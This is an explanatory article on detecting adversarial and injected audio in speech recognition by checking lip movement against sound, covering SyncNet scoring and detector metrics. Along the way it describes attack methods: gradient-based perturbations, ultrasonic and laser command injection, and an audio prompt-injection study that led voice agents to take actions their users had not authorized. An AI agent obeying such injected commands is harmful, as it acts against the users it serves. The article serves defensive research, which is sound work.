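# Lip movement and audio consistency checks for detecting adversarial audio in speech recognition

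## What attacks on speech recognition could a view of the speaker's lips expose?

A lip consistency check compares recorded audio with video of the speaker's mouth to catch cases in which a speech recognizer outputs words that nobody in view said. Attackers can cause these errors by adding a faint, specially computed noise to real speech, or by getting speech into the recording that the visible person never uttered. The false text then passes to software such as a voice assistant, a captioning service or a program that writes meeting minutes. Speaking moves the lips and jaw in step with the sound, so video of the face provides a second record of the speech that an attacker who controls only the sound cannot change.

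### How a perturbation misleads a recognizer

A digital recording is a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second. A recognizer cuts the list into short frames, measures the energy at each frequency in each frame, and feeds the result to a neural network. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer that uses 50 frames a second. For each frame, its network outputs a probability for every letter, a space and a blank symbol. A sequence of these symbols becomes a phrase when repeats are merged and blanks are then dropped, so "a a b – – b", where "–" is the blank, becomes "abb". Many sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Newer recognizers such as OpenAI's Whisper write the text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the sound and the pieces already written.

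Training a recognizer means adjusting the network to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct text a low probability. An attacker turns the procedure round, leaving the network alone and adjusting the sound. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, state the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation δ that solves

minimize c · L(f(x + δ), t) + ‖δ‖², with |δ| ≤ ε at every sample.

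Here x is the original recording, f the recognizer, t the phrase the attacker wants and L the loss for that phrase. ‖δ‖² is the total energy of the perturbation, ε caps the change to any single sample, and c balances fooling the recognizer against keeping the perturbation quiet. Every step from waveform to loss is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate which way to change each sample, take a small step and repeat. The resulting mix of real speech and a small computed perturbation is called adversarial audio. In an untargeted attack, any wrong text will do, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct text instead of choosing a phrase. *TransferBreaker* (2026) lists evading moderation, keyword search and compliance monitoring among the reasons for untargeted attacks.

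Carlini and Wagner began with a loose limit on the size of the perturbation and tightened it until they could find no solution. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and succeeded every time. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which puts its peak at about one thirty-fifth of the speech's peak. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The attack needed complete knowledge of the network (a "white-box" attack), and they fed the altered file directly into the recognizer without playing it over a loudspeaker.

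### The threat to current recognizers

Recognizers still have this weakness after eight years of improvement. Pizarro and colleagues attacked four types of recognizer, including Whisper, using 100 English recordings and a randomly chosen target sentence for each. When the victim model ran at the same numerical precision as the attacker's copy, it transcribed between 92 and 100 of the recordings exactly as their target sentences, depending on the model. That held even when they also penalized any part of the perturbation too loud to be masked, or hidden by a stronger sound close to it in time and frequency.

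Attacks are harder when the sound is played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone all distort the perturbation. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), Protopopov judged that earlier attacks that worked under these conditions were not truly imperceptible. Making a transcript wrong is easier than making it contain words the attacker has chosen. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), altered speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a smartphone's microphone still produced a word error rate of 78 percent. Live speech is also harder to attack because the attacker does not know what the speaker will say next. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes a system that predicts the coming words with a language model and computes a three-second perturbation in about 0.6 seconds, which is fast enough to keep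 up with a conversation.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) avoids the timing problem by playing a precomputed sound, about one second long, from a nearby loudspeaker just before someone speaks or during a pause. The sound is shaped to resemble a phone notification or a car horn, and the same sound works whoever speaks and whatever they say. One mode of the attack adds a chosen phrase to the start of an otherwise correct transcript. The other replaces the whole transcript, because the sound makes the recognizer output the attacker's sentence and then the symbol that ends the text. Over the air, the first mode succeeded in 91.5 percent of trials on average and the second in 89.5 percent. When the researchers played "Next week's meeting is cancelled" in this disguised form during a recorded meeting, an open-source note-taking program included the cancellation in its summary.

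However, in the indoor tests the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. The disguise was also imperfect. Listeners rated the sounds' naturalness between 2.4 and 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for genuine environmental sounds.

The targets now include models that act on speech directly. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguised their perturbations as natural reverberation and induced commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take actions their users had not authorized. Receiving video along with the sound is not enough to protect a model; some component has to compare the two explicitly. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that an attacker who altered only the audio misled a video question-answering model in 96 percent of cases,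 while the model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85.

### What the camera would see

With adversarial audio, people still hear the original words, and the speaker's lips match them. *Decoding Deception* (G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) describes a recording of "Okay Google, open Youtube" that a compressed version of Whisper transcribed as "Okay Google, uninstall Youtube". A camera facing the speaker would have shown the lips closing for the "p" of "open", but no sound in "uninstall" closes the lips. The video would therefore match the audio but conflict with the transcript. In the related GhostPrefix attack, the speaker's lips still match their own words, but the transcript also contains a phrase for which there was only a chime and no lip movement.

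In injected speech, the recording contains words that the visible person did not say. One form is replaced speech, where someone swaps the soundtrack of a video of a person talking. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such cases by laying a different utterance over each real speech video, changing its speed by up to a fifth where necessary to fit the length. Some of the new utterances came from another person. Others came from a different recording of the same person, so only the words were wrong. In a stronger version, the researchers also used programs that redraw the lips to fit the new soundtrack, a process called retalking, which largely removes the visible mismatch.

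The other form of injected speech is a command from outside, which arrives while the visible person is silent or nobody is in view. The simplest method is to play the command aloud. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) cites malicious phone apps that played synthetic speech to nearby voice assistants, but anyone in the room could hear those commands. Ultrasound makes them much harder to hear. *METAGUARDIAN* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) puts the usual range of ultrasonic attacks at 16 to 40 kilohertz, mostly above human hearing, and traces them to a flaw in the microphone's amplifier, which adds a little of the signal's square as well as making the signal larger.

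The attacker exploits the squared term in the microphone's response. Let v(t) be the spoken command and let the transmitter send (v(t) + 1) · cos(2πFt), where F is an ultrasonic frequency. Squaring this gives ½(v(t)² + 2v(t) + 1) plus components around twice F. The microphone's filter removes the ultrasonic components and leaves a signal that includes a copy of v(t), so the recording contains speech that was never audible in the room. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent such signals through a tabletop from a small transmitter hidden underneath. Their system also imitates the owner's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech, to get past voice authentication. It activated the assistants on six smartphones with median success rates above 89.8 percent. A camera on the table would have shown the owner's lips closed while the phone accepted a command such as "turn on camera".

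A laser can do the same from much farther away. Sugawara and colleagues found that microphones respond to light of varying brightness as if it were sound. They controlled many smart-home devices with a 5-milliwatt beam, the power of a laser pointer, while phones and tablets took about 60 milliwatts. The attack worked from up to 110 metres away and through closed windows, and a silent voice command could open a garage door. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, but the owner need not be present, and a lip check cannot compare lips with audio when the room is empty. At most, the system could use the camera to reject commands when no speaker is visible, but it would then also reject commands from anyone calling out from the next room.

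### What the attacker controls

A lip check is most useful when the attacker controls the audio but not the video. An attacker with a loudspeaker, a laser or access to the audio of an online meeting can manipulate only the sound, so the camera still shows what the user was really doing.

An attacker who submits a finished digital file controls both the audio and the video. They can edit the lip movements to match different speech, or add a perturbation to the pixels as well as to the waveform, and can test the file privately as often as time allows before sending it. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked a recognizer that used both sound and video. Their attacker knew all its parameters and altered both inputs.

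A live scene restricts the attacker most, because the attacker can send physical signals into the room but cannot edit the audio or video afterwards. The signal must remain effective after the room's acoustics distort it, and it must either work with any utterance or be ready within a fraction of a second. An attacker who can watch the scene can still choose when to send the signal, as Liu, Innuganti and Yan did when they timed their sounds to the start of speech and to natural pauses.

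An attacker's knowledge of the model matters separately from their access. Without the model's parameters, an attacker can only submit sounds and study the transcripts that come back. Working this way, G and colleagues reached a word error rate of 50 percent only with noise almost as strong as the speech, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5 to 4 decibels. That result applies to one low-effort method and is not a general limit. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a survey (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), lists more than a dozen attacks that don't need the parameters, several of them against commercial services.

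### Two kinds of lip check, and a puzzle

A synchrony check tests whether the sound fits the lip motion, regardless of which words were recognized. It usually relies on SyncNet, a 2016 neural network that scores how well short pieces of audio and video match. A transcript check tests whether the recognized words fit the lip motion. If an attacker injects speech but leaves the video unchanged, either check can detect the mismatch as long as a face is in view. Retalking threatens both checks because it redraws the lips to match the false words.

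A check that compares the transcript with the speaker's lip movements could expose adversarial audio, because the transcript would contain "uninstall" where the lips formed "open". It is much less clear what a synchrony check, which compares the lip movements with the sound, could find. The microphone recorded the person's real speech, and adding noise 31 decibels quieter than that speech does not shift any syllables. If people hear no change, the lip movements still match the sound.

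Ma and colleagues nevertheless proposed a synchrony check for attacks that add noise to both the audio and the video. They expected the noise to weaken the correlation between the two streams and so lower the synchrony score. The score can fall even when the lips match the words, because a neural network computes it from the same altered data that the recognizer receives. Perhaps the network reacts to noise of any kind, in which case random noise of the same strength should lower the score about as much, and quieter attacks should go undetected. Perhaps a perturbation computed against the recognizer also disturbs the synchrony network, as perturbations sometimes carry over from one model to another. Or the drop may come from the altered pixels, in which case it would vanish against an attacker who alters only the audio. These explanations imply different results in a real product, and a good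 detection score alone cannot show which is right. Ma and colleagues also note that their audio noise became more perceptible as they raised its size limit, so listeners could notice some of their attacks.

### How to read a detector's results

Suppose a check examines 100 attacks and 100 genuine utterances, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 |
| Genuine utterances | 10 | 90 |

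Here, the check flags 80 percent of attacks (the detection rate) and 10 percent of genuine utterances (the false alarm rate). The attack success rate describes the recognizer rather than the check. Wen and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks (80 of 90). It is twice the number of caught attacks divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or 0.84. The equivalent score for the genuine class is 0.86, and Ma and colleagues report the average of the two. F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10,000 utterances included 100 attacks, the same check with the same two rates would raise 990 false alarms and 80 correct ones, and the F1 score for attacks would fall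 to 0.14.

All these figures also depend on a threshold, the score at which the check raises an alarm. Ma and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best average F1 on one set of recordings and applied it unchanged to another. AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three attacks receive synchrony scores of 2, 3 and 6 and three genuine clips receive 4, 5 and 7, the attack has the lower score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

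Two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely at the low false alarm rates a usable product needs, because AUC averages over all thresholds. At the 10 percent rate in the table, a voice assistant that receives thirty commands a day from a household would wrongly refuse about three.

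## How does a program measure whether lips and sound agree?

A synchrony check relies on regular links between the mouth and the voice. Speech tends to get louder as the mouth opens and quieter as it closes. The consonants p, b and m also require the lips to shut completely, and a program can match each visible closure to a moment in the sound.

### How closely the mouth follows the voice

In *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech*, Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues (2009) measured how closely mouth movement follows the voice in recordings of 20 people speaking short English sentences such as "place green by D2 now". They traced the area of the mouth opening in every video frame and correlated it with the loudness of the voice. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation. The average was 0.45, and individual speakers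 ranged from 0.31 to 0.65. In longer passages of English prose and in French conversation, where the researchers used the distance between the lips instead, the averages were only 0.22 to 0.29. But these figures dropped to about zero when the researchers paired the lips from one recording with the sound from another.

Mouth opening and loudness both vary mainly 2 to 7 times a second, roughly the rate of syllables. *Modulation transfer functions for audiovisual speech* (2022) links loudness changes that occur 3 to 4 times a second to mouth movements, and slower changes, 1 to 2 times a second, to movements of the whole face and head.

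The mouth often moves before the sound starts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that in words beginning with p, b or m, the lips were already half closed 137 to 205 milliseconds before the sound began, depending on the consonant. They concluded that mouth movements lead the voice by 100 to 300 milliseconds. Schwartz and Savariaux (2014), in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech*, objected that this holds only after a pause, when the lips can close in silence. In the middle of a phrase, closing the lips also dampens the preceding vowel, so people can hear the closure as well as see it. When Schwartz and Savariaux recorded a French speaker saying syllables without a break, the sound led by up to 20 milliseconds and the lips by up to 70. The sound can come first in k and g because the tongue releases the consonant before the lips move. For speech in general, they estimate that the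 sound can lead by up to 40 milliseconds and the lips by up to 200.

A program that compares lip movement with sound has to allow for a time shift between them. *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) analysed about 13 hours of Spanish television broadcasts. With no shift, the typical correlation between mouth opening and loudness was about zero. At the best shift for each clip it was 0.29, typically with the mouth 160 milliseconds ahead. The values were nearly the same, 0.28 and 0.31, for artificial talking heads whose lips a program had animated to fit the sound. This correlation alone would therefore be weak evidence about a short command, and an attacker could defeat the check by animating a speaker's lips to fit the audio.

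### How SyncNet turns lips and sound into vectors

*Out of time*, by Chung and Zisserman, presents SyncNet, which was developed for television, where sound and picture can be several hundred milliseconds out of sync. Average viewers start to notice when the sound is about 125 milliseconds late or 45 milliseconds early. SyncNet learns from examples which features of the lips and the sound belong together. Earlier programs identified individual speech sounds and mouth shapes, or correlated features that their designers had chosen.

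SyncNet processes 0.2 seconds of video and audio at a time. The video input is five consecutive grayscale images of the mouth, each 111 pixels square. The audio input is 13 numbers for each of 20 time steps. These numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, summarize how the sound's energy is distributed over frequency, with more detail at low frequencies, as in human hearing. *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation* (Nayak, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) describes how later users of SyncNet commonly supply an image of the face instead of the mouth alone.

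Each input goes through its own encoder, a convolutional network that applies small learned filters across the grid or images and reduces the input to a vector of 256 numbers. The vector for lips closing on a "b" should be close to the vector for the sound of a "b", but the individual numbers don't need to have a meaning that a person could name.

Chung and Zisserman trained the encoders on about 600 hours of BBC news, without transcripts or labels. A matching pair was five video frames with their own sound. To make a false pair, they kept the frames and shifted the sound by up to two seconds within the same clip. Because the voice and the face always belonged to the same person, the encoders could not succeed by learning which voices go with which faces.

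Training minimizes the following loss over N pairs:

E = (1 / 2N) · Σ [ y · d² + (1 − y) · max(m − d, 0)² ], where d = ‖v − a‖

Here v is the video vector, a is the audio vector and d is the straight-line distance between them. The label y is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a shifted one, and m is a fixed margin. A matching pair adds d² to the sum, so training pulls its vectors together. A shifted pair adds to the sum only while d is less than m, so training pushes its vectors apart until the distance reaches m. With a margin of 10, for example, a matching pair at distance 3 adds 9, a shifted pair at distance 4 adds 36, and a shifted pair at distance 12 adds nothing.

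Some of the broadcasts were dubbed or out of sync, so Chung and Zisserman trained the network once, used it to discard supposedly matching pairs with large distances, and trained it again on the rest.

This training does not establish how SyncNet responds to adversarial audio. All its false examples were ordinary speech out of sync with the video, and Chung and Zisserman changed the sound itself only by varying the volume by up to 10 percent. Apart from any background noise in the broadcasts, nothing trained the audio encoder to ignore added noise.

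### Offset, distance and confidence

A single 0.2-second window is often not enough to judge synchrony, since it may fall in a pause. Chung and Zisserman found the right alignment from one window 81 percent of the time, counting errors too small for a viewer to notice as correct. Averaging over a whole clip raised this to more than 99 percent.

To score a clip, the program slides the sound against the video and measures the fit at each position. Chung and Zisserman tried shifts of up to one second. *syncnet eval*, an adapted copy of the public SyncNet code, tries every shift from 15 video frames early to 15 frames late, or 0.6 seconds each way. For each shift k, it averages the distance over all T windows in the clip:

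D(k) = (1 / T) · Σ ‖v(t) − a(t + k)‖

The code then returns three numbers:

- the offset, which is the shift k at which D(k) is smallest;
- the synchrony distance, which is that smallest value, min D(k);
- the synchrony confidence, which is median D(k) − min D(k).

If the lips and the sound match, D(k) dips sharply at one shift, and the depth of this dip is the confidence score. If they are unrelated, D(k) is almost flat, so the confidence is close to zero.

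*A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) proposed the distance and confidence, which it called LSE-D and LSE-C, as standard measures for computer-generated lip movements. For genuine clips from LRS3, a widely used collection of TED talks, it reports an average distance of 6.96 and an average confidence of 7.59. The confidence is the median minus the distance, so the average median is 6.96 + 7.59 = 14.55. The lip and sound vectors are therefore about twice as far apart at a typical wrong shift as at the right one.

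Because the program takes the smallest value over all shifts, a constant delay does not count against the speaker. This is useful for webcams and video calls, which often delay sound and picture by different amounts. However, a check based only on distance or confidence would also accept a person's own speech if it arrived half a second late. A stricter check could compare the offset with the equipment's usual delay.

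The same disturbance can affect the distance and the confidence differently. Noise that moved the audio vectors away from the video vectors by the same amount at every shift would raise the distance but leave the confidence unchanged. If the noise obscured the timing of the syllables, the dip in distance would be shallower and the confidence lower. Nayak and colleagues found a correlation of −0.74 between the two scores in genuine LRS3 clips, so clips with a larger distance usually, but not always, had lower confidence.

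### Turning a score into a decision

The simplest check flags an utterance if its confidence is below a threshold. Evidence from dubbing gives an idea of where the threshold could lie. Prajwal and colleagues scored videos from YouTube with their original speech, videos with dubbed or live-translated speech, and videos that they had combined with randomly chosen speech. The last column adds the two averages to recover the median:

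| Soundtrack | Distance | Confidence | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 7.77 | 7.05 | 14.81 |
| Dubbed or translated speech | 12.63 | 0.90 | 13.53 |
| Randomly chosen speech | 17.12 | 2.01 | 19.13 |

With a threshold of 4, a clip with the average confidence for original speech would pass, and clips with the averages for the two mismatched groups would fail. The choice of score still matters, because the random speech fits worse than the dubbing by distance but slightly better by confidence.

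Averages do not show how many individual clips a threshold would misclassify. When Chung and Zisserman used SyncNet for active speaker detection, the task of finding which visible person is talking, they used one speaker's video to choose the threshold at which misses and false alarms were equally frequent (the equal error rate). They then applied it to five other speakers. When they averaged the scores over 100 frames, or four seconds at SyncNet's 25 frames a second, the F1 score was at least 99.8 percent for each speaker. Over 10 frames, or 0.4 seconds, it ranged from 83 to 98 percent.

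Their task did not involve attacks, but the effect of length should also apply to voice commands, many of which last only a second or two. Nayak and colleagues likewise found that SyncNet's scores vary more in short clips, although the average stays the same for clips of 1 to 30 seconds.

The equal error rate is a poor way to set the threshold for a voice assistant, because almost all of the assistant's users are genuine. A developer would do better to score many genuine utterances and set the threshold so that, for example, only 1 percent of them score below it. Those recordings should come from the product's own cameras and users, since genuine speech scores lower in difficult footage.

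### What SyncNet responds to

The gradient calculation that attackers use against a recognizer can also show which parts of a clip influence SyncNet's score. Nayak and colleagues computed how much a tiny change to each pixel and audio sample would alter the synchrony distance. The pixels around the mouth had the strongest influence of any in the video, even though the network received the whole face.

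For the audio, Nayak and colleagues marked the stretches with large gradients and calculated the share of each speech sound's total duration that fell inside them. Silences between words and sentences ranked very high, which they take to mean that the network checks for lips that move when there is no speech. The most influential speech sounds were those made with both lips, such as p and b, or with the lower lip against the teeth, such as f. The network gave little weight to how wide the mouth opens for different vowels, although guidelines for human dubbing treat open vowels as important.

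This analysis used German video podcasts, mainly of the former chancellor Angela Merkel, filmed in close-up with good light and little movement. Nayak and colleagues expect the results to generalize, but other speakers and camera angles could change the ranking. If the ranking holds, the chance of catching false speech depends partly on its wording. A "b" heard while the lips are open should lower a clip's score sharply, but a phrase with its pauses and lip closures in the right places could score well even if its vowels are wrong.

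Nayak and colleagues also compared SyncNet with human judgement. They stretched or compressed the audio or video around a single speech sound, putting the two out of step by 40 to 240 milliseconds, and analysed ratings from 70 people. Larger mismatches generally got worse scores from both people and SyncNet, but small changes to the audio track worsened SyncNet's scores much more than people's. A lip check could detect timing errors that viewers overlook, but it might also react to harmless glitches in a video call. The experiment changed only timing, so it does not show how quiet noise affects SyncNet's scores.

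### Designs after SyncNet

Prajwal and colleagues modified SyncNet to train a program that generates lip movements. They used colour images, a deeper network and a different measure of agreement:

P = (v · a) / (‖v‖ · ‖a‖)

P is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Because the network's last step removes negative values, P lies between 0 and 1, and it is treated as the probability that the pair is in sync. In a test on matching and mismatched pairs, the modified network was 92 percent accurate with five frames of video, 87 percent with three, and 79 percent with one. A still image of an open mouth fits many sounds, whereas a short sequence also shows whether the mouth is opening or closing.

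Other researchers changed how the network handles time or expresses its result. SyncNet estimates one shift for the whole clip, but Shalev and Wolf (2020), in *End to End Lip Synchronization with a Temporal AutoEncoder*, predict a separate shift for each frame, so their method can follow a delay that changes during the recording. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Convolutional SyncNet*, criticize the widespread use of InfoNCE, a loss that trains a network to rank the true match above a set of wrong ones. The output is hard to interpret because ranking does not require scores to have a fixed meaning. They instead trained a convolutional network with a loss derived from binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no decisions. This suits a security check better, because each utterance's score has to be compared on its own with a fixed threshold.

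The original SyncNet confidence is still a common measure of synchrony. *LatentSync* (2024) uses it to score generated lip movements, and also uses a SyncNet to supervise the generator during training. Without that supervision, the generator tended to infer the lip shape from the cheeks, the eyes and the muscles around the mouth rather than from the sound. Generators trained this way learn to produce video that a synchrony network rates as matching the audio, which makes such scores less reliable for detecting retalking.

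SyncNet learned only whether lips and sound line up, but several newer detectors start from an encoder that has already learned to represent speech more fully. One such encoder is AV-HuBERT, a network for audiovisual speech recognition. During pretraining, it watches unlabelled videos of people talking with parts of the input hidden, and learns to predict which automatically formed sound category belongs in each gap. Pretraining sometimes removes the whole audio or video stream, so the finished network can work with either one alone. Buitrago and Hernando adapted a version trained on English videos to recognize Catalan. On real television footage, it made errors on 19.6 percent of words when using both sound and lips, compared with 23.1 percent for a version trained on sound alone. The lip features are therefore of some use outside the language they were originally trained on.

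*AV-Lip-Sync+* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) describes a deepfake detector built on AV-HuBERT. The detector runs the encoder on the lips with the sound blanked out, on the sound with the lips blanked out, and on both together. For each frame, it subtracts the sound-only vector from the lips-only vector, takes the absolute value of each component, and attaches the result to the vector from the combined run. Another network then uses patterns across the whole sequence to estimate the probability that the clip is fake.

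This design keeps much more information than SyncNet's single distance, and the later network can learn which components of the difference matter. But it has to learn this from labelled fakes, so it may recognize the flaws of particular deepfake programs instead of a general mismatch between lips and speech. An injected command leaves the video untouched, so it would show none of those visual flaws.

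### Why the comparison has to come before the average

The detector that Zong and colleagues built in 2026 combines several ways of comparing the streams. It first resamples the audio and video features so that both have one vector for each time step t. For each step, it then forms

c(t) = [ a(t) ; v(t) ; a(t) ⊙ v(t) ; |a(t) − v(t)| ]

The semicolons join the four parts end to end into one long vector, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. The product is large and positive where both vectors have strong values of the same sign, so it represents agreement. The absolute difference represents disagreement. The detector pools the sequence only after this step, summarizing it as a single vector of fixed length. A small network then uses that vector to decide whether the clip is genuine.

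Averaging over frames before comparing the sound with the mouth can hide a mismatch. As a simplified example, suppose one number describes the sound in each frame, 1 for loud and 0 for quiet, and another describes the mouth, 1 for open and 0 for closed. Over four frames the sound is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the mouth is 0, 1, 0, 1. Both average 0.5, so a program that averages first would find perfect agreement, even though the absolute difference is 1 in every frame.

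Zong and colleagues trained one version of their detector that pooled each stream over the whole clip before combining them. It flagged about 6 percent of the videos in which they had replaced only the soundtrack and 7 percent of genuine videos, so it did no better than guessing on these attacks. Versions that combined the streams frame by frame caught 92 to 94 percent of these attacks, with false alarm rates of 0.6 to 1.9 percent. The pooled version still caught more than 80 percent of retalked videos, probably because the redrawn mouths had visual flaws that remain after averaging.

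The order of the steps mattered more than the product and the absolute difference. When Zong and colleagues only placed the audio and video vectors side by side in each frame, the detector caught almost as many replaced soundtracks as with the full formula. Adding the product and difference raised detection of retalked videos by five or six percentage points, but the overall AUC was about 0.99 either way. Using the whole face instead of the lips lowered the AUC far more, to 0.53, even when the comparison was frame by frame.

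SyncNet also compares the streams before averaging, but the average can still hide a short insertion. Suppose 0.4 seconds of the sound in a four-second clip is false. If the genuine part has the LRS3 average distance of 6.96 and the false part has the typical wrong-shift distance of 14.55, the clip's average distance would be 0.9 × 6.96 + 0.1 × 14.55 = 7.72, about the same as the average for Prajwal and colleagues' videos with original speech. The confidence would be about 6.8, well above the example threshold of 4.

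A frame-by-frame score could reveal the insertion. *syncnet eval* calculates one by subtracting each frame's distance, at the best overall shift, from the median for the clip, then smoothing the result over nine frames. In this example, the score would drop from about 7.6 to about 0 for ten frames. The code does not return these values, so a developer would have to change it to use them. Individual windows are much less reliable than whole clips, so a check that reacted to every brief dip would raise more false alarms. Smoothing over a longer period would reduce them but also hide short words.

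Work from 2025 addresses how to locate short edits and how training data can mislead a detector. Zong and colleagues cite a method by Anshul and colleagues that models patterns over time within and between the audio and video streams, and aims to find where a video was manipulated. They also cite a study by Smeu and colleagues on accidental clues in deepfake datasets, such as a silence at the start of a clip. A detector can score well on such data by detecting the silence, without comparing lips and sound. Training only on real videos, as Chung and Zisserman did, avoids this shortcut because the network is never trained on fake clips that contain these silences.

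## How well does a synchrony score detect adversarial audio?

SyncNet's confidence score separates attacked clips from genuine ones well when the added noise is strong, but much less well when the attacker computes the noise carefully and keeps it quiet. The direct evidence comes from one experiment, which Ma and colleagues released in 2019 and revised in February 2021. They altered both the video and the sound in every test, so their figures do not show how well the check detects adversarial audio alone. Research on noisy speech and active speaker detection fills part of that gap, and suggests that the score falls mainly because noise disturbs SyncNet rather than because the lips and the sound disagree.

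### The recognizers and the attacks

Ma and colleagues attacked two speech recognizers that used both audio and lip video. One was trained on LRW, a collection of 1.16-second BBC television clips, and chose the spoken word from a list of 500. The other was trained on GRID, in which volunteers read six-word sentences made up of a command, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb, in that order.

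They used two attacks on the word recognizer. The simpler one takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Here y is the correct word, L is the recognizer's loss for it, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient ∇L. Every audio sample and every pixel therefore changes by the full limit ε, which differs between audio and video. With an audio limit of 256, a sample of 3,000 becomes 3,256 or 2,744.

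The iterative attack takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(m) = clip(x(m − 1) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(m − 1)), y)))

The clip function pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. Because the attack can change direction between steps, many samples end up well inside the limit, and the attack usually does more damage than a single step with the same ε.

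The attacks on sentences were targeted. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, a web page of sample clips from the study, includes videos that the recognizer transcribed in full as "lay red at C eight soon". In the partly targeted attacks, the transcript only had to come close to the target. For the target "bin blue at A zero please", the word error rate was up to 50 percent, so up to three of the six words could differ.

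The sample clips also show the limits on how much the attacks could change the audio and video. For words, the audio limit was 256, 512 or 1,024 and the video limit was 4, 8 or 16. The sentence attacks used the same audio limits but only 4 and 8 for video. These numbers fit the usual digital scales, on which an audio sample runs from −32,768 to 32,767 and a pixel from 0 to 255. On those scales, the smallest limits allow a change of 0.8 percent of full scale in the sound and 1.6 percent in the picture, and the largest allow 3 percent and 6 percent.

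For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations peaked 31 decibels below the speech on average. If a recording peaks at about 9,000, a limit of 256 gives the same ratio, and a limit of 1,024 is 12 decibels louder. So even at the quietest setting, the perturbations in this experiment were probably at least as loud as those in a typical attack from 2018.

### The detection results

The detector runs SyncNet on each clip and flags the clip if the synchrony confidence is below a threshold. This confidence is the depth of the dip in distance between audio and video at the best time shift. The detector doesn't require training a new network, needs example attacks only to set the threshold, and works alongside any recognizer.

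The table gives the range of AUC that Ma and colleagues found across the different limits. The last two columns, which are not their results, convert each AUC into error rates by assuming that the scores of genuine and attacked clips follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Attack | AUC | Equal error rate (illustration) | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, words | 0.83–0.99 | 25%–5% | 16%–83% |
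| Iterative, words | 0.77–0.90 | 30%–18% | 10%–30% |
| Partly targeted, sentences | 0.74–0.84 | 32%–24% | 8%–18% |
| Fully targeted, sentences | 0.83–0.90 | 25%–18% | 16%–30% |

Detection was worse when the limits were tighter and when the attack was better optimized. The 0.99 figure applies only to one-step attacks, the crudest of the four. An attacker who can compute one step can usually compute a hundred, so the iterative and targeted rows better indicate how well the score would detect a serious attack.

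Fully targeted attacks were easier to detect than partly targeted ones, probably because changing all six words takes a larger perturbation than changing some of them. This gives the defender a small advantage against an attacker who needs an exact command. But even the best result for a fully targeted attack, 0.90, would mean missing about 70 percent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, if the bell curves are a fair approximation.

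The rows for words and sentences are not directly comparable because they use different recognizers, recordings and attacks. The partly targeted attacks on sentences produced the lowest AUC in the experiment, even though GRID sentences last about three seconds, which should help SyncNet by giving it more windows to average.

Ma and colleagues also report F1 scores, which are easy to misread as accuracy on attacks. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of attacks and genuine clips, and the check misses a share e of the attacks and wrongly flags the same share e of genuine clips. Then

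F1 = 2(1 − e) / (2(1 − e) + e + e) = 1 − e

The score for the genuine class is the same, so the average is also 1 − e. For example, an average F1 of 0.75 would mean that the check misses 25 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 25 percent of genuine utterances. A household that gives thirty commands a day would have seven or eight of them refused.

But the two error rates need not be equal. A check that misses 10 percent of attacks and flags 39 percent of genuine clips also has an average F1 of about 0.75. Ma and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. A product would need one that keeps false alarms low, and would catch fewer attacks as a result.

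The threshold also favours the detector, because it was set on validation recordings altered by the same kinds of attack used in the test. A real defender would not know the attacker's method or limits in advance, so the F1 scores are optimistic. The AUC is unaffected because it does not depend on a threshold. The LRW recordings also suit the detector, since they come from BBC broadcasts, as did SyncNet's training data. None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning that each was computed to fool the recognizer without also trying to keep SyncNet's score high.

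### Short clips give an unsteady score

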